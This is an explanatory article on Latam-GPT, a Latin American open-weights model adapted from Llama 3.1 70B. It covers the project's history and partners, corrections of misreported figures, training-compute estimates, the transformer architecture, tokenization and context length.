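# Latam-GPT: Architecture, Training Compute, Open Release and Test Results

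## What Latam-GPT is and the terms needed to follow its story

Latam-GPT is a large language model made for Latin America and the Caribbean. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one small piece after another. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates the project. The first released version, LatamGPT 1.0, has 70 billion parameters and works in Spanish, Portuguese and English. Anyone has been able to download it since about 1 June 2026. CENIA and its partners built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta had already trained and published. They trained Llama further, first on a large body of regional text and then on examples of requests with suitable answers.

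The download's full name, Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0, gives the starting model, its size and the last training stage. The basic facts come from the model card, the documentation that developers publish with a model. There is a copy in a user's repository, *StudioRose95/aaaaaaaaaaaaa*, on Hugging Face, the website where developers share most open models. According to the card, a technical report is coming "soon". Most of the other published figures come from interviews, slides and government documents, where readers can easily mistake a planned number for a measured one.

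### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Alexandra García, who heads data and partnerships for the project, estimates four characters per token in Spanish, which makes 200 billion tokens equal to about 1.3 million books of 300 pages. Her estimate appears in *ILIA 2025* (2025), the Latin American AI index that CENIA produces with the United Nations' economic commission for the region. That edition also gave a target of 300 billion tokens for version 1.0. The model card reports about 297 billion tokens for LatamGPT Corpus 1.0, the text of the first stage, or about 1.9 million books at García's rate.

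A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers that make up a model and that training adjusts. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes of memory. The consultancy Access Partnership gave the parameter count as "70000 parameters" in *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026), presumably a mistranslation of the Spanish *70 mil millones* (70 billion).

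Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Suppose the text includes the sentence "El pastel de choclo lleva pino", about a Chilean dish of seasoned minced meat (*pino*) under a crust of ground maize (*choclo*). After the word "lleva" ("contains"), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If "pino" gets 2%, the error, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, is 3.9. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make "pino" more probable. If that probability rose to 20%, the error would fall to 1.6. These probabilities are invented, but Meta used this procedure on more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1.

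The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token and not yet to follow instructions. Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* includes a sample of how such a model behaves. Given the prompt "I believe the meaning of life is", the model starts by writing about making others happy, and within a few sentences it is writing something like a dating profile. Given the question "¿Qué lleva el pastel de choclo?", a base model might well add three more questions about recipes, because web pages with one such question often have several.

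A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. Developers save many checkpoints so they can recover from crashes and compare stages of training. A published model is also a checkpoint, and Latam-GPT's training started from one, Llama 3.1 70B.

Continued pretraining (CPT) is the same next-token exercise on new text, starting from the weights of a finished base model. The usual reason for it is to save money. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a Hebrew model, notes that leading models train on trillions of tokens and that repeating this work is very expensive. The Southeast Asian project SEA-LION also uses CPT, starting from Nvidia's Nemotron models, in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). LatamGPT's 297 billion tokens are about 2% of what Meta had used. In the example of the dish, this stage should mainly change the content. In Mexico a *pastel* is a sweet cake, so a model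 trained on little Chilean text could plausibly describe a dessert. After enough Chilean recipes, minced meat becomes the likelier continuation, but the model still continues a text and does not reliably answer a question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training on example instructions and answers, so that the model follows requests. It mostly changes the form of the model's answers. Asked about *pastel de choclo*, the model now gives the ingredients in a sentence or two and stops. SFT is a poor way to add missing knowledge. If the model still wrongly treats the dish as a dessert after the earlier stages, its answer will probably be polite and well organised but still wrong.

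Open weights are weights that anyone may download, whether or not the developers also publish the data and the code. News reports often use the broader term "open-source" for Latam-GPT, as AFP's launch story, *Latam-GPT* (2026), did. "Open weights" is the safer term for version 1.0 because the model card listed the training corpus as still to come and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 still applies. In July 2026 the project's LatamGPT page on Hugging Face held the fine-tuned model and a small text classifier, but not the checkpoint between the two training stages.

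### Who made it

CENIA is a research centre that grew out of Chile's national AI policy of 2021, according to the introduction to an interview with its director, Álvaro Soto, in RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set up three main teams for Latam-GPT. One collects, filters and anonymises the text, a second trains the model, and a third handles ethics and the terms on which institutions lend their material. Omar Florez, a Peruvian researcher who had worked at IBM, Intel and Twitter, leads the pretraining. Datysoc, a Uruguayan group that works on technology and rights, advises on copyright.

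The public backing came through Chile's science ministry, MinCiencia. Its handover document, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, traces the project to a technical proposal CENIA made in 2023. The ministry took it up because it fitted the national policy, and sought funding from CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. The ministry, CENIA and CAF signed an agreement in April 2025. AFP reported that the funds came mainly from CAF and CENIA's own resources.

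Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the cloud servers for the training. The Data Observatory, a Chilean foundation, did much of the work of preparing the text. Its executive director, Rodrigo Roa, says in *ILIA 2025* that his staff processed over a billion documents and helped design the systems that clean, classify and select them. The University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile, has been building a computing centre meant for later versions. Microsoft joined much later, in October 2026, with cloud credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026).

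Most of the other partners mainly supply text. CENIA's staff went "door to door" among universities, libraries, ministries and foundations, starting with existing contacts. Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina, three Mexican research centres and the council of rectors of Chilean universities were among the first to join.

Meta did the original pretraining for version 1.0 of Latam-GPT, but most lists of the model's makers omit it. Latam-GPT's *LATAM GPT* page describes a model built and pretrained entirely in the region, which does not fit version 1.0.

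### Why the counts of institutions and countries differ

The number of institutions mostly rose over time. At the first announcement, CENIA cited more than 30 institutions and more than 60 experts, the Buenos Aires Times reported. In September 2025, La Nación's *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* (2025) reported 33 alliances signed during 2024. At about the same time, García gave a count of over 40 that included individuals as well as institutions, and she had another 40 agreements in preparation. At the launch in February 2026, Soto cited 65 formal alliances, according to the Chilean outlet TVR, while Access Partnership reported more than 60 institutions and close to 200 specialists. The model card lists more than 75 institutions.

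Some sources also kept using old figures. On the day of the launch, *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), on Chile's official promotion site, Marca Chile, still listed 30 institutions and 60 specialists. In October 2026, TeleSemana gave a figure of about 60, months after the card's figure had passed 75.

The country counts are harder to compare because they measure different things. In 2025 García's partners came from 12 countries, only ten of them in Latin America. By the launch the total was 15, and both TVR and MinCiencia use that number for the alliances. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) uses the phrase "together with 15 other countries", which would make 16 with Chile but is probably a misreading of the same count.

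The figure of eight countries seems to come from mistaking a partial list for a complete one. AFP wrote that contributions had come from countries "including" Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, which credits AFP, describes the institutions and specialists as spread "across eight countries".

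The figure of 20 comes from the model card, which lists the countries, including Puerto Rico, that the training data cover. A country can be covered without having a partner in the project, because the corpus also draws on open sources such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. So 15 is the better figure for how many countries took part.

### The problem the project set itself

Soto told Marca Chile (2025) that existing language models are "quite limited in the knowledge they have about the region". He told AFP that the models' training data include some from Latin America, but as a fairly small proportion. TeleSemana reported that, according to the project's promoters, Spanish makes up about 4% and Portuguese about 2% of the text that goes into large AI models. Those shares would include text from Spain and Portugal, so the Latin American share must be smaller still.

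Next-token training makes it fairly clear why this should matter. Each document that contains a fact nudges the model slightly towards it, so a fact that appears in three documents gets far less reinforcement than one that appears in thousands. Local usage suffers in the same way as local facts. La Nación gave the examples of "nos vemos" ("see you"), which in Buenos Aires is a very loose promise to meet, the changing acronyms of local bureaucracy, and Guaraní words that models make up.

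Some independent evidence suggests that the gap exists and is moderate. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models on a set of questions about Latin American culture and a set about Spain created by a similar process. With both sets in Spanish, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered 81.5% correctly on Latin America and 88.0% on Spain. For Mistral-large, the difference was only about two points. Some of the difference may arise because the two sets contain different questions, which may not be equally hard.

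CENIA responded by looking for text that other developers had probably not used. Florez has said that much of it is not on the public web. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, written when the plan was still for a model with around 50 billion parameters, mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

The stated aim in the model card is an "open, multilingual, and culturally relevant model" that narrows the gap in representation. Ministers and CENIA also have a political aim, which they call technological sovereignty. They want people in the region to be able to build and adapt such systems themselves. Soto compares the model to an engine that governments, universities and companies can put into cars of their own design. He has not presented it as a rival to the big commercial chatbots, and Alejandro Barros of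 the University of Chile told AFP that it had "no chance" of being one on its budget. It is therefore fairer to judge the model by whether it has better knowledge of the region than the alternatives available to its users, including the Llama model it started from.

### Main dates

- October 2023: CENIA starts the project.
- February 2025: CENIA and the science ministry announce it publicly, with the launch set for June of that year, as Valverde reported in *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* (2025).
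- 10 February 2026: President Gabriel Boric, CENIA and the main partners present the model in Santiago.
- Around 1 June 2026: the weights become available for download. A hosting service's page, Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), has 29 May as the publication date, and the project updated the files on 8 June.

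## From a 50-billion-parameter plan to an adapted Llama 3.1, 2023 to 2025

The model now available for download differs in size and origin from the one CENIA announced in February 2025. The announced model was to have about 50 billion parameters, and early press accounts did not mention Meta. By June 2025 the project was building on Meta's Llama 3, and the finished model has 70 billion parameters.

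### The plan announced in Paris

CENIA had been experimenting for some time before the announcement. Its annual report, *Memoria año 2024* (2025), describes early versions that staff trained across several of the centre's own computers, each with multiple GPUs. The report also says that the University of Tarapacá's computing centre would "in the short term" allow models with more than "100 billones" of parameters. This literally means 100 trillion, since a Spanish *billón* is a million million, but CENIA almost certainly meant 100 billion. So in March 2025, CENIA still expected to train larger models on hardware in the region.

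The public announcement came at the AI Action Summit in Paris. InfoQ's *Latin America Launches Latam-GPT to Improve AI Cultural Relevance* gave the size as 50 billion parameters and compared the model to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI never published a parameter count for GPT-3.5, so the comparison is little help in judging size. Matching GPT-3.5's ability was a modest target, since that model was already more than two years old.

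Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's general manager, gives the most detailed version of the plan in El Cronista's *El proyecto que busca poner a América Latina en el mapa*, which predates the planned June 2025 launch. He describes 55 billion parameters, "que son 300 billones de tokens" ("which are 300 *billones* of tokens"), equivalent to 12 terabytes of data. This cannot be right as printed, because parameters are not tokens and, even if *billones* here means billions, the token count does not match the volume of data. At García's estimate of four characters per token for Spanish, 300 billion tokens take up about 1.2 terabytes. Twelve terabytes would be about 3 trillion tokens, the figure Valverde printed in February 2025.

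The early plan was therefore probably for a model of 50 to 55 billion parameters and a collection of up to 3 trillion tokens. CENIA seems likely to have intended to train the model from scratch, starting from random parameters, though the evidence does not prove it. That much text would suit training from scratch, and a 50-billion-parameter model could not have been a straightforward adaptation of Llama 3.1, which Meta published with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

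### When and why CENIA chose Llama

The earliest dated mention of Llama seems to be in Reuters' *Latin American countries to launch own AI model in September*, from 17 June 2025, which describes the model as based on "Llama 3 AI technology". Llama 3.1 was new when *Llama 3 Cheat Sheet* (Crouse, 2024) reviewed it in July 2024, so it cannot have been part of the original 2023 proposal. CENIA settled on Llama between February and June 2025 if the 50-billion-parameter figure from February was still the plan, but could have done so as early as the summer of 2024 if that figure was already out of date.

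CENIA does not appear to have announced or explained the decision. The long case study of Latam-GPT in *ILIA 2025*, which CENIA co-published, gives the new size of 70 billion parameters and describes the work as developing a "homegrown language model". It does not mention Llama, which is a serious omission because most of what the model can do comes from Llama.

Staff remarks suggest some of the reasons, and money was clearly one. Reuters reported that the project had no dedicated budget and that Soto hoped a demonstration would attract funds. Adapting an existing model is a much cheaper way to get something to demonstrate. Carlos Aspillaga, an engineer at CENIA, gave another reason in Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, also from mid-2025. He argued that it was still feasible to "adopt and adapt existing techniques" but might not be in five years,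 and that doing it now would let the region build its own know-how. Florez wrote "Reuse, do not re-train" in slides for the Digital & AI Summit in Lima (2026).

### Wrong figures still in circulation

The change of plan left many wrong numbers in the press. Some are probably mistranslations of *mil millones* or *billón*, and others come from confusing parameters with tokens or words.

| Where and when | Printed figure | Likely correct figure |
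|---|---|---|
| Valverde, February 2025 | 55 trillion parameters | 55 billion parameters, the plan at the time |
| Context, mid-2025 | 70 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters |
| Brookings, November 2025 | around 50 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Latin America Reports, February 2026 | 70 billion words | 70 billion parameters |

The Brookings figure was out of date. The same article describes the model as built on Llama 3, which has no 50-billion-parameter version. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, a June 2026 blog post comparing LatamGPT with its base model, vgaraujov puts the training text at roughly 230 billion words. That fits the model card's 297 billion tokens, at about 1.3 tokens per word. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* correctly describes the model as a Llama 3.1 70B further pretrained on 300 billion tokens.

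### The missed release dates

The launch was first planned for June 2025. That month, Chilean officials moved it to September, Reuters reported. By mid-August the team expected to release an initial version late in the year, mainly for developers and institutions, according to The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* (2025). A version for the general public was to follow once the infrastructure and governance rules were in place. *ILIA 2025* also gives the end of 2025 as the date for a "preliminary version". The presentation took place in February 2026, and the weights were released about a year after the original launch date.

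The day after the presentation, Latin America Reports wrote that the first version would come out "in September this year", meaning 2026. Most likely, the writer reused a text from mid-2025 without noticing that "this year" referred to 2025.

CENIA has given no clear public reason for the delays. One plausible cause is that CAF signed its agreement with the project only two months before the first launch date. Another is that the Tarapacá computing centre, which Valverde had described as a way to speed up training, was still months from opening when *ILIA 2025* appeared, and the team was renting Amazon's servers instead.

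### The arithmetic of training from scratch

Developers estimate the work of training a model with a simple rule:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller calculations within the run, such as relating the tokens of a long text to one another. It also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before the final run.

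Florez's slides apply the rule to two cases, both with 70 billion parameters. Training from scratch would use 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 840 million PFLOP

Continued pretraining of Llama would use 300 billion:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP, or 126 million PFLOP

The number of parameters is the same in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from using less text. Adapting takes about 15% of the computation. Florez's estimate of the training time also falls to about 15%, but the estimated cost falls only to 30%. Both totals are planning figures. For the actual corpus of 297 billion tokens, as reported in the model card, the rule gives just under 125 million PFLOP.

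The slides contain two mistakes. One slide gives the budget as "126M FLOPs", which is too low by a factor of 10¹⁵. Another labels both cases "from scratch", although the smaller one is continued pretraining.

Florez's comparison understates the case for adapting, because the two models would not have been equally good. Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took 6.3 billion PFLOP, 50 times the compute of the continued pretraining and more than seven times that of Florez's from-scratch case. A new model trained on 2 trillion tokens would have needed far more compute than the adaptation, with less than a seventh as much training text as Llama.

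CENIA also could not have saved resources by training a new 70-billion-parameter model on the 300 billion tokens alone, which is about four tokens per parameter. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which Florez's estimates draw on, found that a ratio closer to 20 makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

Regional partners would also have supplied only a small share of the data for training from scratch. In 2025 García counted about 200 billion tokens from partner institutions, and 4.5 trillion when web and collaborative data were included. At least nine-tenths of a 2-trillion-token training set would therefore have come from the web and other shared sources, which Meta and its competitors also use.

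The cheaper route had some precedent with the same starting model. AMD's *Continued Pretraining* describes Poro 2, a Finnish project that adapted the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Its developers report that the adapted models are substantially better at Finnish than Meta's own instruction-following versions and still solid in English. AMD makes the processors the project used, so it has an interest in the method's success. Finnish was also an easier target because Meta did not list it among Llama 3.1's supported languages. Meta did list Spanish and Portuguese, so CENIA had less room to improve the model's command of those languages and more room to improve its knowledge of the region.

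Brookings describes LoRA, a method that needs even less compute because it adds small trainable modules to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. It suggests separate modules for Argentine slang or Chilean health-insurance procedures. Such modules can take days to train instead of months, but they are better suited to adjusting a model's behavior than to absorbing hundreds of billions of tokens of new text. Continued pretraining was therefore a reasonable middle option for a project whose main asset was its corpus.

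### What the project gave up

CENIA lost control over most of the training data when it adapted Llama. García told The World that the team wanted "a model where you know where the data comes from" and that it used all the data with explicit permission. That cannot be true of the whole model, because the project's corpus makes up only about 2% of the training text, and Meta chose the other 98% and has not published it. Even the project's corpus includes web pages from Common Crawl. Crouse noted in 2024 that Meta's use of public information could bring Llama into conflict with copyright law, and permissions from libraries and universities in the region do not resolve that issue.

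CENIA also inherited Llama's tokenizer, any cultural assumptions in its training data, and Meta's licence, which Featherless lists for the released model.

The base model's knowledge was also dated. Google Cloud's *Llama 3.1 405b* gives December 2023 as the knowledge cutoff of the largest model in the family, and Meta gave the same date for the 70-billion-parameter version. When LatamGPT 1.0 became available for download, most of its general knowledge therefore stopped about two and a half years earlier. The regional corpus may include more recent documents, but it could not bring everything up to date. The delays worsened this drawback of adapting an existing model, since a June 2025 release would have narrowed the gap by a year.

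### Apertus, a model trained from scratch

In September 2025, the technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a family of open models. The larger one has 70 billion parameters, like Latam-GPT, but its developers trained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens instead of adapting an existing model. The rule gives 6.3 billion PFLOP of training compute, about the same as for Llama 3.1 70B and 50 times as much as for Latam-GPT's continued pretraining.

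That work gave the Swiss most of what CENIA had to give up. They selected the whole training set themselves, documented it so that others could rebuild it, published checkpoints from the course of training and chose a permissive licence. They could do so because they had Alps, a public supercomputer with thousands of suitable processors. Brookings takes the Swiss model as proof that a country can build its own system, but only with sustained public investment, strong coordination between institutions and centralised capacity. CENIA had much less of all three. (The article also credits Latam-GPT with a corpus in over 1,500 languages. That number probably belongs to the Swiss project, since LatamGPT 1.0 works in three.)

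Apertus's open data would have made it an attractive base for Latam-GPT, but CENIA was already training version 1.0 on top of Llama when Apertus came out.

### Whether an adapted model counts as sovereignty

Critics call the project's sovereignty weak for different reasons, only some of which concern Llama. Brookings warns of "hidden dependencies", because an adapted model keeps the assumptions of its base. Before the use of Llama was widely known, Alexander Diztzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, argued in El Cronista that every nation should have at least one language model of its own, because models reflect the culture of their developers. Diztzend gave the example of Chinese models that do not discuss the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square. By that standard, LatamGPT 1.0 is at best partly Latin American, because it is adapted from Llama.

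Other objections would also apply to a model trained from scratch. Ulises Mejías, who studies digital inequality at the State University of New York, told The World that local data are not enough if a project reproduces the same economic and political structures. Sebastián Lehuedé of King's College London asked whether such models will help with inequality, human rights and climate change, and whether the communities that supply the industry's minerals and labour will benefit. Rivero (2026), in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*, worries mainly about competition. Large companies can tune their own models on Spanish and Portuguese data at little cost, so any advantage Latam-GPT has in regional knowledge may not last.

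CENIA replies that sovereignty lies more in what people in the region learn to do than in who trained the first set of weights. In a Wired interview that Rivero quotes, Soto says that Latin America "cannot sit around waiting" for foreign companies to ask what it needs. Soto also points out that the region's academics have had few chances to work on the inner workings of a large model, and compares them to someone who wants to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. Aspillaga makes much the same argument about know-how.

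This answers the charge of dependence fairly well, but not completely. Meta cannot withdraw weights already downloaded, and CENIA can use its corpus, test questions and trained staff again with another base model. But the data used to train Llama is undisclosed, and unless CENIA finds the means to train its own base model, the next version will depend on someone else publishing a good open one. The project has also depended on outside companies for computing. The team did part of the training on Amazon's servers in the United States, and TeleSemana reported that by October 2026 the model was running on Microsoft's cloud.

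## The Llama 3.1 70B network that the project took over

LatamGPT 1.0 almost certainly has the same internal structure as Llama 3.1 70B. CENIA's training changed the values of the parameters but not their number or arrangement. Both models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta's Llama Team chose a standard "dense" transformer, which uses every parameter to process every token, because it is more stable to train than designs that use only some of the parameters at a time. The paper attributes the improvement over Llama 2 to better data and larger scale more than to the architecture.

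Following the words "El pastel de choclo lleva" through the network until it assigns a probability to "pino" as the next word helps show what the parts do.

### From words to vectors

The tokenizer is a separate program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Common words have an entry of their own, and rarer words are made up of several entries. Suppose the tokenizer cuts the phrase into six tokens: "El", "pastel", "de", "cho", "clo" and "lleva". (This split is only an illustration.)

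The network's first part, the embedding, is a table with one row of 8,192 numbers for each vocabulary entry. The program looks up the rows for the six tokens, and each token becomes its row of numbers, called a vector. At this stage the vector for "pastel" is the same in a Chilean recipe, a Mexican birthday invitation and an English text about pale colours, because only the later layers bring in the context.

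### Inside one of the 80 layers

The 80 layers have the same structure, but each has its own parameters. A layer changes every token's vector, x, in two steps:

x ← x + attention(norm(x))

x ← x + feed-forward(norm(x))

Each step calculates a correction and adds it to the vector, so information from earlier layers carries through unless a later layer cancels it. "Norm" stands for normalization, which divides the vector's 8,192 numbers by their root mean square, bringing their typical size to about 1, and then multiplies each by a learned factor. Without it, the numbers could grow or shrink out of control over 80 layers.

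**Self-attention** is the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another. For each token, the layer multiplies the vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "lleva", it compares the query of "lleva" with the key of every token so far by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives a score for each token, which the layer turns into a weight:

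weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √128) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens so far)

The weights add up to 1. If "pastel" gets 0.5, "clo" 0.3 and the other four tokens 0.2 between them, the result for "lleva" is half the value of "pastel", plus three-tenths of the value of "clo", plus small contributions from the rest.

A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because the model has to predict text it has not yet seen. The vector for "pastel" therefore contains no information from "choclo". The information that this *pastel* is a savoury pie can appear only in the vector for a later token, at "clo" or "lleva".

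The layer makes this calculation in 64 parallel "heads". Each head has its own queries of 128 numbers, so different heads can pick up different relations between words. A fourth matrix combines the 64 results into one vector of 8,192 numbers.

**Rotary position encoding** makes the scores depend on the distance between tokens. The layer treats the 128 numbers of each query and key as 64 pairs and rotates each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. The score then depends on the difference between the angles, so the four-token distance between "pastel" and "lleva" affects their score in the same way at the start of a text as a thousand tokens later. The pairs rotate at different speeds, which lets the fast ones capture small differences in position and the very slow ones capture large differences.

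**Grouped-query attention** saves memory. In the original transformer every head has its own keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each set of keys and values. This matters when the model writes, because the program keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. For one token it has to store

80 layers × 2 × 8 heads × 128 = 163,840 numbers,

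or about 0.33 megabytes at two bytes each. With 64 key-value heads it would be 2.6 megabytes. For a text of 32,768 tokens, sharing reduces the total from about 86 gigabytes to 11.

**The feed-forward block** then processes each token's vector separately. Two matrices each expand the 8,192 numbers to 28,672. One of the two results passes through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The block multiplies the two results together, number by number, so the first works as a gate that lets parts of the second through or shuts them off. A third matrix reduces the 28,672 numbers to 8,192 again:

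feed-forward(x) = W_down × [SiLU(W_gate × x) ⊙ (W_up × x)]

The symbol ⊙ stands for the number-by-number multiplication. Meta's paper lists this design under its usual name, SwiGLU.

### From the last layer to the next word

After the 80th layer and a final normalization, the network multiplies the vector for "lleva" by an output matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry. An exponential formula like the one for attention then turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has learned enough about Chilean food, "pino", or its first piece, should be among the most probable entries.

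The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The example code in the Hugging Face model card sets a "temperature" of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about 3.2 times as probable. The code also limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

### Counting the parameters

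The dimensions above are enough to calculate the model's size, and Meta's paper gives most of them. The exact vocabulary size, 128,256, comes from the configuration file, a short text file that software reads to build the network. Meta restricts access to its own repository, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes, but adapted versions of the model on Hugging Face include copies of the file. These copies also show that the matrices have no extra constants to count and that the embedding and output matrices are separate.

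| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix and combining matrix | 2 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 134,217,728 |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 8,192 × 1,024 | 16,777,216 |
| Feed-forward block | 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 | 704,643,072 |
| Two normalizations | 2 × 8,192 | 16,384 |
| **One layer** | | **855,654,400** |
| 80 layers | 80 × 855,654,400 | 68,452,352,000 |
| Embedding and output matrix | 2 × 128,256 × 8,192 | 2,101,346,304 |
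| Final normalization | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| **Whole model** | | **70,553,706,496** |

The network has about 70.6 billion parameters. The Hugging Face page for *Wayfarer-Large-70B-Llama-3.3*, an adaptation of a later Meta model with the same dimensions, lists the same figure. On the project's LatamGPT page, it is rounded up to 71B. About 80% of the parameters are in the feed-forward blocks, 17% in attention and 3% in the embedding and output matrices.

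### What CENIA kept and what it changed

The model card mentions no change to the network. The count of 71B parameters is consistent with an unchanged network but does not prove it, since 10,000 extra vocabulary entries would add only 0.16 billion parameters. The hosting service Featherless provides better evidence. According to its *Models & Model Compatibility*, it accepts only models whose matrices, including the embedding, have exactly the same shapes as those of a supported base model. Featherless hosts LatamGPT 1.0, so the layer and vocabulary sizes should match Meta's. Some adaptations would not meet this requirement. For example, Hugging Face's *Llama-3.1-70B-FLDx2 / config.json* lists a vocabulary of 128,264 entries, eight more than the original.

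CENIA started from Meta's base model, which had no training in conversation, so it had to add a chat template, a fixed pattern that marks who wrote each message and where it starts and ends. In Meta's format for its own chat models, a header names the writer of each message and a special token marks the end. According to LatamGPT's card, the model uses a "predefined chat template and special tokenizer configuration", and users should not alter either because answers may get worse or fail to stop properly.

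The LatamGPT page lists a bug report about the model repeating the word "assistant" in a loop when used through an API, which lets other programs use the model. A likely cause is that the software did not treat the end-of-message token as a signal to stop. The model would then write the header of another message, and only the word "assistant" would be visible because most software hides the special tokens. veden's *Endless generation* reports much the same problem with a different adaptation of Llama 3.1 70B. A file of generation settings seems to have fixed it in that case.

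### The tokenizer and the region's languages

Meta built the vocabulary from 100,000 entries of tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer, and 28,000 more for selected languages other than English. The remaining 256 are reserved for special tokens such as the marker that opens a text. On a sample of English, the new tokenizer averaged 3.94 characters per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Meta reports that the 28,000 entries reduced the number of tokens needed for text in those languages and improved results, without affecting English. It gives no separate figures for Spanish or Portuguese.

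Only rough estimates of tokens per word exist for LatamGPT. vgaraujov's word count gives about 1.3 across the three languages, and García's rate would give about 1.5 for Spanish if an average word is six characters long, including the space. Neither seems to be a direct count. Both suggest that the tokenizer handles ordinary Spanish reasonably well, and García's estimate would put Spanish about level with English.

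The tokenizer probably splits regional words into more pieces. Tokenizers of this type give single entries to sequences that are frequent in the text used to build them, and Latin American names and dialect words are very rare in web text, according to Florez's slides. CENIA's training cannot change how the tokenizer splits a word like "choclo", however many Chilean recipes the corpus contains. The model can still learn the word because its layers can combine the pieces, but those pieces also occur in unrelated words.

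The disadvantage should be greatest for Indigenous languages. Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun form long words by adding several endings to a root, and Meta's 28,000 extra entries are unlikely to include many of these pieces. The tokenizer can encode any text by falling back on single bytes, but the result may be long. If a language needed, hypothetically, three tokens per word instead of 1.3, the same text would take 2.3 times as much computing, and a fixed number of tokens would hold less than half as many words. It would be easy and useful to count the actual tokens per word in Quechua or Guaraní text.

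A project that trains from scratch can choose its own vocabulary. Hugging Face's *ALIA 40b* describes a model for 35 European languages with a vocabulary of 256,000 entries, twice as many as Llama's. The same increase would have added only about 3% to LatamGPT's parameters. It would have been harder to train the parameters for the new entries from scratch and adapt the rest of the network to a different way of splitting text, with a corpus of 297 billion tokens. Keeping Meta's tokenizer was sensible for Spanish and Portuguese. It is a poor basis for Indigenous languages, though LatamGPT's card lists none among the languages that version 1.0 supports.

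### Context length: 128,000 or 32,768 tokens

The context length is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, including both the user's text and the answer. Meta gives 128,000 for Llama 3.1, or exactly 131,072 in the configuration file. LatamGPT's page on Featherless lists 32,768. At García's rate, the two lengths are about 255 and 64 book pages.

The lower figure is the limit set by the host, Featherless, which serves every model of the Llama 3.1 70B type with a context of 32,768 tokens. Featherless' *Llama-3.1-70B* (2025), the page for an almost unmodified copy, lists a context of 32k and also mentions that the model supports 128k.

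This does not show how well LatamGPT works with long texts. Raschka points out in *Why context length matters* that the maximum length the software accepts differs from the lengths seen in training. Meta did most of its pretraining on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens and then lengthened them. The lengthening took six stages and about 800 billion tokens for the 405-billion-parameter model, and Meta used similar recipes for the smaller models. After each increase, the team checked that results on short texts had recovered and that the model could find a single fact placed anywhere in a text of the new length.

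The configuration file also adjusts the rotary encoding for this purpose. Of the 64 pairs in each query and key, the 29 slowest turn at an eighth of their original speed, so that positions far apart still produce angles within the range covered in the model's earlier training. The 29 fastest, which encode the order of neighbouring words, keep their original speed, and the six in between are slowed by less than the slowest 29.

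CENIA's model card gives neither a context length nor the length of the training sequences. If the team trained only on short sequences, as many projects do to save compute, the model may have lost some of the original Llama's ability to handle long texts, even though the software still accepts 131,072 tokens. Users with long documents may want to test the model on them before relying on it.

### Training data up to December 2023

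Near the end of pretraining, Meta added more recent web pages to bring the base model's knowledge closer to the December 2023 cutoff, but events from 2024 onwards are missing. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has no information about Mexico electing Claudia Sheinbaum president in June 2024. LatamGPT can have learned this only if CENIA's own training text mentions it, and even then its answers may remain outdated, because far more text supports the older information. The model card lists difficulty in recognising outdated information among the main limitations.

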